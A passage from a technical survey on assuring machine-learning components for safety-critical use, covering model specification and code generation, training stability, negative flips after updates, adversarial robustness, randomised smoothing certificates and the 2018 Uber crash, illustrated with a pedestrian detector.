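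The SONNX working group, led by Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, is developing a safety profile to fill these gaps. The task is large, since *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counted 193 ONNX operators. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, shows what the result might look like for a small subset of them. Each operator has a description for human readers, a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that a more detailed version meets the specification, and C code that a tool extracts from that version.

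Valot and colleagues (2026) have doubts about SONNX, although Valot also co-wrote a paper on it. They object that the ML community hasn't widely adopted the format, and that fixing the algorithm for each operator rules out hardware-specific optimisations and makes the program much slower. Jenn (2026), in *SONNX*, says the group aims to meet safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard, which would help with adoption but not with speed.

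Once the model has a clear description, a code generator can turn it into C, a programming language that safety engineers already know how to review. emmtrix's *New Open-Source Release* (2026) describes a generator whose programs request no extra memory while running and have a fixed sequence of steps and a fixed memory layout. This makes it easier to calculate the longest time the program could take. This limit matters for the detector because a car at 20 metres per second travels two metres in a tenth of a second.

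Code generators support only some kinds of network. Valot and colleagues tried two, onnx2c and ACETONE, and always had to adjust the exported ONNX model first. Neither could handle the type of layer in the weight estimator, so the researchers rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software. In the 2026 work, they used Scade's qualified code generator, so they did not need low-level tests of the generated code, but they still had to compare their hand-built design with the ONNX description.

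They also kept the weights in a separate file, so that retraining wouldn't change the code. Some avionics chips store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from training computers, so converting the weights may require reversing the bytes. When the program starts, it checks the file against a checksum to detect corrupted weights.

Plain C on an ordinary processor is probably too slow for a large camera network. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) extends another model format, NNEF, to record how the work is divided for parallel processing, and demonstrates this on an embedded Nvidia platform. An assessor could then trace the parallel program back to the trained model, although that alone wouldn't reduce the program's rounding errors.

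### Proofs that allow for rounding

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of repairing a proof by leaving a margin, because nobody knows how large the verifier's own error might be. An example of such a margin is verifying a brightness change of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999.

A sounder method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result and rounds them outwards. On the two-digit machine, 1.21 becomes the range from 1.2 to 1.3. The true value is always inside the range, but the ranges widen as the calculation goes on, so the verifier may fail to prove a true property. The proof also applies only to the kind of arithmetic it assumes. If an engineer switches to Winograd convolution or 16-bit numbers, the team needs a new proof. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to come with explicit requirements for the deployed program. In the detector's safety case, these would become derived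 requirements on the compiler settings and the chip.

Quantising the network before the proof avoids much of this trouble. Integers add exactly as long as nothing overflows, so with 64-bit integers both sums with $10^{16}$ give 1. Quantisation changes the network once, when 0.114 becomes 0.12, but afterwards every chip that follows the same integer rules gives the same answer. The team then has to test and verify the quantised network instead of the original. Methods for this are still being researched, and ONERA's *Formal Verification of Quantized Neural Networks on Embedded Platforms* advertised a doctoral project on them starting in October 2026.

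If a network has only a few inputs, each with a limited set of values, the team can test every combination. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes this and argues that it meets EASA's requirements for verifying both the trained model and the deployed program. Four inputs with 100 values each give 100 million combinations, which take about 28 hours to test at 1,000 runs per second. If the team runs the deployed program on the actual chip, the test includes all its rounding errors. Testing every input is impossible for the pedestrian detector, because there are $256^{100}$ possible greyscale images of even 10 × 10 pixels.

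## Does training twice give the same module?

A bit-for-bit match between a deployed program and its trained model covers only that version of the model. If the detector's team adds 2,000 images of wheelchair users and retrains the network, the test results, explanations and any proofs in the safety case will be about weights that the car no longer uses. Training stability determines how much of that evidence the team can keep.

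### Why repeated training gives different networks

Two training runs on the same images usually produce different networks. The starting weights are random, and the training program shuffles the images and often crops or mirrors them at random. A number called the seed fixes these choices, but it doesn't control the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which can also vary between runs.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect of each source of randomness separately. For each source, they trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, while holding the other sources fixed. The networks were about 90% accurate. Pairs that differed only in their starting weights classified 10.7% of the test images differently. The figure was 10.6% for image order, 10.5% for GPU rounding, and 10.7%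 when all the sources varied at once.

The sources of randomness have similar effects because training amplifies any difference, however small. The researchers also changed a single starting weight by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of the images. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also reports similar effects from different sources of randomness, in a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from only five runs.

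Linear models, by contrast, all gave identical answers on the test set after the same one-bit changes. Their loss has a single minimum, so every run converges to it. A network with even one hidden layer can have many minima with nearly equal loss, and a tiny change can send training to a different one. Some of these minima represent the same function, since swapping two units in a layer together with their weights changes no output. The team therefore has to compare the outputs of two versions to find out whether they differ.

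In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training, copied a partly trained network and slightly changed the copy. They then trained both networks and mixed their weights in various proportions. If the mixtures had a higher loss than the two trained networks, the networks had ended up in different valleys of the loss. Changing one weight early in training reliably caused this, but the same change later did not. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random starting weights, although extra pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. A team that continues training from the previous detector's weights can therefore expect smaller changes than one that starts afresh.

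Some tasks leave little room for variation between training runs. *Eddeep* (2026) describes a system that corrects distortions in MRI scans. Training one of its networks with six different seeds gave final losses that varied by only 0.44%. That network's loss constrains only a few parameters that apply to the whole image, whereas a pedestrian detector has to learn far more.

### What equal accuracy hides

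Suppose two versions of the detector each answer 95% of the same yes-or-no test cases correctly. They can disagree on anywhere from 0% of the cases, if they fail on the same ones, to 5% + 5% = 10%, if their failures don't overlap at all. The 90% accurate networks above could have disagreed on at most 20% of the cases, and they disagreed on about half that many.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found that retraining a network hardly changed its true average accuracy. Jordan trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times and got an average test accuracy of 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Some runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so they had mostly been lucky with particular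 test images.

Results on single images, however, varied between networks. One photograph was classified correctly by 36% of the networks and another by 61%. If these had been images of pedestrians, whether the detector found them would have depended on the seed.

Jordan also found two situations in which true accuracy does vary between runs. One is a difference between training and test conditions, which is hard to avoid for a car. The other is unstable fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained network on a new task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that for its fine-tuned language models, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions. The usual error bar covers only the variance from the choice of questions.

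D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied this second situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on data like the training data. Such models can still behave very differently on other data, because nothing in the training process favours one over another. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained network. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

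| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Strongly altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy across copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would be most accurate on the altered images. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those with unusual settings. Part of that increase comes from the low accuracy on the unusual photographs, since two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

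D'Amour and colleagues also retrained two medical models ten times each. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its performance varied more between runs on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, but the difference was still unlikely to be chance in a test that allowed for the sample sizes (p = 0.007). The other model identifies skin conditions, and its accuracy for some skin types varied more between runs than its overall accuracy did. Chance could easily explain this for one of the two larger groups (p = 0.29), but less easily for the other (p = 0.03). The researchers call the skin results exploratory.

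The results of formal verification can vary even more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, using a different random seed for each. On average, a verifier could prove for 54.3% of the test images that no slight change in brightness would alter the network's answer. The standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. However, Le and Cao stopped each training run when it reached 99.4% accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. They also limited the verifier to five minutes per image, so some of the spread in its results may reflect how easy each network was to analyse.

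Training ten networks and using the one with the most proofs may not reliably select a better network. The proofs hold for the chosen network, but on a second task, finding frost in images of Mars, the correlation between results on two halves of the test images was as low as 0.31, so the best network on one half could easily be mediocre on the other. Retraining might also lose whatever made the chosen network good.

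### A formal measure of stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined uniform stability, which limits how much one training example can matter. Let $S$ be a set of $m$ training examples, $A_S$ the model trained on it, and $A_{S^{\setminus i}}$ the model trained without example $i$. Training has uniform stability $\beta$ if

$$\big|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)\big| \le \beta \quad \text{for every } S,\ i \text{ and } z,$$

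where $\ell$ is the loss and $z$ is any labelled input. This is a strict condition, because it has to hold for the worst training set, the worst omission and the worst input.

Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most $2\beta$. With $\beta = 1/100{,}000$, a team could replace 1,000 images and know that the loss on any input had changed by at most 0.02. Much of the old safety evidence would then still apply, except for cases close to a decision threshold.

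Uniform stability also limits how much worse a model can be on new data. If the loss is never above $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples,

$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the average loss on the training examples and $R$ is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. Take $m = 100{,}000$, $\beta = 1/100{,}000$, $M = 1$ and 95% confidence, so $\delta = 0.05$. The square root is $\sqrt{3.00/200{,}000} \approx 0.0039$ and the bracket is $4 + 1 = 5$. The gap is therefore

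$$0.00002 + 5 \times 0.0039 \approx 0.02.$$

A training loss of 0.03 would then guarantee an expected loss of at most about 0.05 on new images, without any test set. But the result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1/1{,}000$, the bound on the gap is about 1.55, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) notes that the bound gives no meaningful guarantee once $\beta$ reaches $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about 1/316 here. Later bounds are sharper, but they still require a value for $\beta$.

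Some older methods achieve a small $\beta$. Support vector regression, which penalises complicated models, has $\beta \le \kappa^2/(2\lambda m)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $m$ is the number of training examples, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the inputs as the method represents them. With $\kappa = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100,000 examples, the bound is 1/100,000.

Nobody has established a comparably small $\beta$ for practical deep networks. The theorem assumes that training involves no randomness and doesn't depend on the order of the examples, and ordinary network training meets neither condition. If the loss just counts errors, $\beta$ can only be 0 or 1, because removing one example either never changes whether an answer is right or changes it for some input. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by using a smoother loss that also penalises answers that are only narrowly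 right.

Other researchers have tried to extend the theory to the way networks learn. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proved that the usual training method is stable if it takes few steps and the loss is smooth enough. But *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) argues that such bounds typically become useless when the number of steps far exceeds the number of examples, which is when large networks are expected to fit their training data perfectly. Many of these proofs also require a small change in the data to change the weights only slightly, which the one-bit experiments make hard to believe.

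El Harzli and colleagues avoid this requirement by proving that a network is stable if its early layers are stable and the next layer passes on essentially one combination of their outputs. However, their bound on the change in output grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they assume an ideal training method that finds the smallest weights that fit the data.

A better proof may not give a small bound on $\beta$, because the true $\beta$ of ordinary network training is probably large. If changing the last bit of one weight alters a tenth of a network's answers, removing a training image probably does too, since it changes many weights by more than that. EASA asks applicants for bounds on performance with new data, but accepts that the bounds for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it suggests using bounds from a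 large separate test set.

### When an update breaks something that worked

Suppose the old detector finds 9,900 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians and the new one finds 9,930. The new version might find 80 people whom the old one missed, but miss 50 whom the old one found. Researchers call these 50 cases negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

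$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right}),$$

which is 50/9,900, or about 0.5%, in this example. If most of the 50 are children at dusk, the update could make the car more dangerous despite its higher accuracy.

Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 tasks, and each new version failed at least 10 of those its predecessor had solved. The negative flip rate was therefore at least 8% for every pair. The new versions were new models rather than retrainings of the old ones, so a detector update might break fewer cases.

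They also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large change in the output probabilities, but no single sign worked best for every task and update. They showed that a system could send some risky cases back to the old model. A car that did this might have to run two detectors and choose between their outputs when they differed.

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that caps the negative flip rate. In practice, distillation approximates the cap by adding a term to the loss that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's. *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions another method, mixing the old and new weights. This should work best when both models lie in the same valley of the loss, which is more likely if the team started from the old weights.

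Protecting old behaviour can make it harder for a model to learn something new, such as a separate class for e-scooter riders. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes keeping a wide gap between the score for the correct old class and the other scores, so that small shifts don't change the answer. The paper warns that this can leave the model poorly trained on the new classes, and compensates with a second model trained on all the classes.

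### Fixed seeds and ensembles

A team can reproduce a model exactly by using the same seed, data, software and deterministic hardware settings. Summers and Dinneen found that the deterministic GPU settings slowed training by about 15%. The slowdown is worth accepting because rebuilding a model shows whether its training records are complete.

A fixed seed makes training repeatable but not stable. If the team adds one image or corrects one label, training takes a different path even with the same seed, and the one-bit experiments show how much the results can differ. EASA links reproducible training to choosing a type of model whose results vary little, so a fixed seed alone shouldn't satisfy EASA.

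Ensembles do reduce the variation. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, so the peculiarities of any one of them matter less. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, disagreement between two complete ensembles fell as they grew:

| Networks in each ensemble | Disagreement |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% |

With an ensemble, the car's chip has to run every network on each camera image. Using five snapshots from a single training run reduced disagreement to 6.1% without extra training, but the chip still has to run five networks. Ensembles also can't remove a weakness that all their networks share, so if the training images contain no wheelchair users, all 20 networks may miss them.

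### How to assess training stability

An assessor could turn these experiments into a protocol:

1. The team sets limits for the variation between runs before it sees any results.
2. It retrains the detector at least ten times with different seeds. In some runs it also replaces images or introduces a few labelling errors, two of the disturbances EASA lists.
3. It compares the runs by their worst result for any subgroup, such as wheelchair users or people at night. Small groups vary more by chance, so it also checks how much random groups of the same size vary.
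4. For each labelled pedestrian, it records how many runs found them, and people review the cases on which the runs disagree.
5. After each update, it counts the negative flips and examines every one that could cause harm.

The number of runs limits which weaknesses the team can find. If a weakness appears in a share $p$ of all possible runs, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs has it is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Ten runs have an 89% chance of including a weakness that affects one run in five, but only a 40% chance of including one that affects one run in twenty. With fifty runs, the chance of including the rarer weakness rises to 92%. The team may also have to repeat the runs as its dataset grows, because *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) warns that a single run can become less reliable even with more training data.

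A manufacturer that sells only one version can test it directly, and results from other training runs can't replace those tests for subgroups with plenty of test images. But the other runs give some information about conditions that the tests barely cover. If ten equally accurate detectors disagree about people carrying umbrellas, the training images were not enough to determine how a detector should treat them, and the version in the car may be right only by luck.

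Agreement between retrained models is weaker evidence than disagreement. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. When a misleading cue is that useful in the training data, every run is likely to learn it, so ten retrained models could agree perfectly and all be wrong.

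## How much may the output change when the input changes slightly?

Once the team has chosen a trained version of the detector, it has to find out how that version behaves when the image changes slightly. Consecutive frames from a parked car differ because the camera adds noise and the light varies. If the score for a person falls from 0.9 to 0.2 between two such frames, the team can infer little about the detector's performance on one from a good test result on the other.

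### A limit on the rate of change

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. The distance $\|x'-x\|$ is usually the square root of the sum of squared changes in the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A known $L$ settles EASA's stability condition, because inputs less than $\delta$ apart then have outputs less than $L\delta$ apart. Local stability is a weaker property that concerns only the inputs near one particular image.

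Suppose the detector reports a person whenever its score is above 0, and $L$ is 4. If an image scores 2, no change to the image smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can lower the score to 0, so the detector still reports a person. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this rule to certify image classifiers.

$L$ is hard to calculate for a deep network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit, but often a very loose one. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million, and the certified distance is too small by the same factor.

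No useful classifier can keep its answer stable around every input. If someone gradually fades a pedestrian out of a photograph, the right answer to whether it shows a pedestrian changes from yes to no at some point. The detector's answer has to change too, and an arbitrarily small change in the image is enough to tip it at the point where it switches. Tests therefore have to check whether the detector's answer changes when the right answer doesn't.

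### Why deep networks are fragile

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an attacker can usually fool an ordinary image classifier with a change too small for people to see.

A detector can be robust to camera noise and still be easy to attack, partly because images contain so many numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose the detector's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and every weight is either $m$ or $-m$. An attacker who moves each number by one brightness level out of 255, always in the harmful direction, changes the score by $150{,}528 \times m/255 \approx 590m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically add up to only $\sqrt{150{,}528}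 \times m/255 \approx 1.5m$. The attack therefore changes the score nearly 400 times as much as the noise does. A deep network often behaves like a weighted sum when its input changes very little, so it can have the same weakness.

Networks also rely on weak cues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes classification problems in which a model can be very accurate by combining many slightly informative cues. For example, a person detector might average 900 independent cues, each with a mean of +0.1 in images with a person and −0.1 in images without, and a standard deviation of 1. A single cue is right 54% of the time, and the average of all 900 is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every cue by 0.2 can make the cues in an image with a person match those in an image without one, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A model that used one strong cue, right 95% of the time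 and too large for the attacker to shift, would make more mistakes on ordinary images but stay accurate under the attack.

### Noise, bad weather and attacks

Mohseni and colleagues point out that engineering guidelines treat natural disturbances as safety hazards and deliberate ones as security hazards, while ML papers often use "safety" for both. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) test robustness to natural disturbances by averaging a model's performance over those it is likely to meet, whereas a test of robustness to attacks measures performance under the worst permitted change.

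| Disturbance | Example | Test | Desired result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected noise | Camera noise in dim light | Add realistic noise throughout the operating domain | The output hardly changes |
| Adverse conditions | Fog, snow | Increase the severity step by step | The answer is still right |
| Deliberate attack | An altered image | Search for the most harmful change | No permitted change causes an error |

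EASA puts the first row under stability and the other two under robustness. It suggests that formal methods could find adversarial cases, which the team could add to the training images. It lists adversarial cases among the tests for the trained model but not for the deployed program. This is odd, because an attacker would face the deployed program. For more detailed methods, EASA looks to MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect and two partners. EASA lists robustness as one of the project's three main topics.

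### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
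| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

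The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within those limits. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the crash, about 22 metres remained and it was too late to stop.

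Unstable classification was one of several failings. The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. After detecting the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Full braking could then no longer prevent the collision, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone.

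Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That estimate covers all the changes, so it doesn't show how much the tracking change contributed. Still, the tracking change is a good example of making a system tolerate an unstable module. A stable classification alone would not have been enough, since the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane whenever it kept classifying her as a vehicle.

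### Measuring flicker

Tests on separate photographs can't reveal this kind of failure. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore built short sequences in which an image gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways, and measured how often the answer changes from one frame to the next. If the answer changes $c_1$ times in the first sequence, $c_2$ times in the second and so on, the flip probability for $m$ sequences of $n$ frames is

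$$\text{FP} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m\,(n-1)},$$

because each sequence has $n-1$ points at which the answer could change. At 30 frames per second, a flip probability of 1% means a change about every 3.3 seconds. A tracker like Uber's would then lose its history every 3.3 seconds.

Real video is harder to score because the camera moves. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) examines a model that labels every pixel of drone video, for example as road or building. Across five scenes, an average of 30.3% of pixel positions changed label between sampled frames, and 26.2% still did after correction for the drone's movement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) follows each traffic sign through the video and measures how consistently the system labels it, leaving out signs tracked for fewer than five frames.

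These measures compare the model's outputs with one another, so they need no labelled images but can't show whether an output is correct.

### Tests at increasing severity

To test models under adverse conditions, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. For each kind, they added up a model's error rates over the five levels and divided the total by AlexNet's, so that hard corruptions would not dominate the overall average.

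ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on the original photographs (23.9% against 43.5%) and also made fewer on the corrupted ones. But corruption added about as many errors for ResNet-50 as for AlexNet, so most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better performance in general.

A safety case needs the results for each condition more than their average. Suppose the detector misses 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.9%, 4% and 20% of pedestrians at five increasingly thick levels of fog. The average, 5.2%, is not the miss rate at any of these levels. If the limit is 1%, the team has to exclude the two thickest levels from the operating domain.

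Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions used in the test, because earlier studies they cite found that training on one type of blur doesn't reliably help with other types. A car manufacturer should still train on fog, but good results in fog are then little evidence of how the model will handle disturbances the team didn't foresee. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the opposite complaint, that such tests often underestimate robustness because they treat every corrupted image as the model's first encounter with that corruption. A car's detector could adjust to steady rain over several minutes, but the team would then have to test the adjusted detector too.

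### Searching for the worst case

To test resistance to attack, the tester calculates how each pixel affects the loss, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, brings any pixel that has moved too far back within the permitted range, and repeats. Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training program:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

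The network learns from the most harmful version of each image that the search can find, with the original label.

A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a retest of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. For most of the models, the originally reported robustness was more than 10 percentage points too high. The paper also cites a comparison of 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing. A model trained to resist one type of attack may be defenceless against another.

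An attack therefore gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of images that a model gets right under every permitted change. A proof gives a lower limit, and *LiST* (2026) recommends reporting both.

### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Verifiers can sometimes prove local stability by tracking the range of possible values through each layer, but this becomes difficult for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability $p$, and there are only two possible answers, the majority answer can't change within the distance

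$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, it is 2.326, so

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.326 \approx 0.58.$$

The formula works because moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues proved that, even for the worst-case network, the probability of the original answer is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. This lower bound is $\Phi(0.726)$, or about 77%, at $r = 0.4$, and falls to 50%, where the majority could change, at $r = 0.58$.

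The tester has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Even if all the noisy copies get the same answer, the tester needs 688 of them to be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99. At 30 images per second, certifying every image would require more than 20,000 runs of the network per second. The certificate also applies only to the majority answer, so a car that ran the network once per image couldn't rely on it.

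More noise allows a larger $R$ but hides more of the image. The smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 67% of unaltered photographs with $\sigma = 0.25$, but only 44% with $\sigma = 1$.

### Current results and their cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist attacks, all published by 2024, with ordinary models. The table combines some of these results with certified ones. A limit of "8 levels" means each pixel value may change by up to 8 out of 255. The certified results instead limit the total distance between the original and altered images.

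| Images and limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Evidence | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels, most robust model | 93.6% | 75.3% | Attack | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4 levels, average of 30 models | 73.1% | 46.7% | Attack | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, distance 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Proof | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof | Hu and colleagues |
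| ImageNet, distance 1, smoothing in 2019 | 57% | 37% | Proof with a small chance of error | Cohen and colleagues |

The model by Hu and colleagues needs no noisy copies of the input. They kept the limit on $L$ tight by using layers that preserve distances, and scaled the network to two billion weights. At a distance of 1, this raised certified accuracy by 8 points over earlier models of the same kind, though it remains below that of the smoothed classifier from 2019. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends Lipschitz certificates to street scenes, using a training setting to control how much accuracy the network gives up for robustness.

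On ImageNet, the attack-resistant models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same architecture. One was 0.4 points more accurate, but Bunzel took the ordinary models' figures from older training recipes, so this may reflect better training in general. An 8-point drop would take a detector from finding 99% of pedestrians to 91%, so it would miss nine times as many in ordinary driving. Bunzel's figures are for classifiers and may not carry over to detectors, but a team would need strong reasons to expect attacks before accepting a similar drop.

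Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce ordinary accuracy. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls the trade-off fundamental and cites work that calculates it exactly for linear models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one family of simplified transformers, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount in all but a special case, even with unlimited data.

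Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) take the opposing view in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They studied classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes, and compared the most robust one with the ideal classifier, which always picks the likelier class. If an attacker can move an input by $\varepsilon$, the two boundaries are at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the ideal boundary is smooth. Defending against a weak attacker therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, provided the model is flexible enough.

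These results are compatible. In the example with 900 weak cues, the attacker can move each cue by the full distance between the two classes, so no model, however flexible, can use those cues safely. The result of Morris and colleagues is informative when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the differences between the classes. It offers little practical reassurance for images, because its guarantee for finite data requires roughly $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With only ten inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 2$, that is $10^{20}$ examples. The loss of accuracy may be largely avoidable in principle, but current training methods usually incur it.

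### Why rain is not a small change

A certified distance of 0.58 is small for a 224 × 224 colour image. If the change is spread evenly, each value moves by less than half a brightness level. Brightening the whole image by a tenth of the full scale, as might happen when the sun comes out, moves it by $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$, or 67 times the certified distance, and a person would still recognise the pedestrian.

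The same distance can also be too large. A pedestrian 60 metres away might occupy 15 × 5 pixels, or 225 colour values. If dark clothing at night differs from the road by 0.03 in each value, removing the person changes the image by $0.03 \times \sqrt{225} = 0.45$. A detector that reports an empty road correctly, with a certified distance of 0.58 around that image, would therefore be guaranteed to miss the pedestrian.

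Training against attacks can still help with everyday disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence made a network considerably more stable under common changes such as noise and tilting, even though attackers had already learned to bypass it. But a team has to measure this benefit, because it can't infer it from a certificate.

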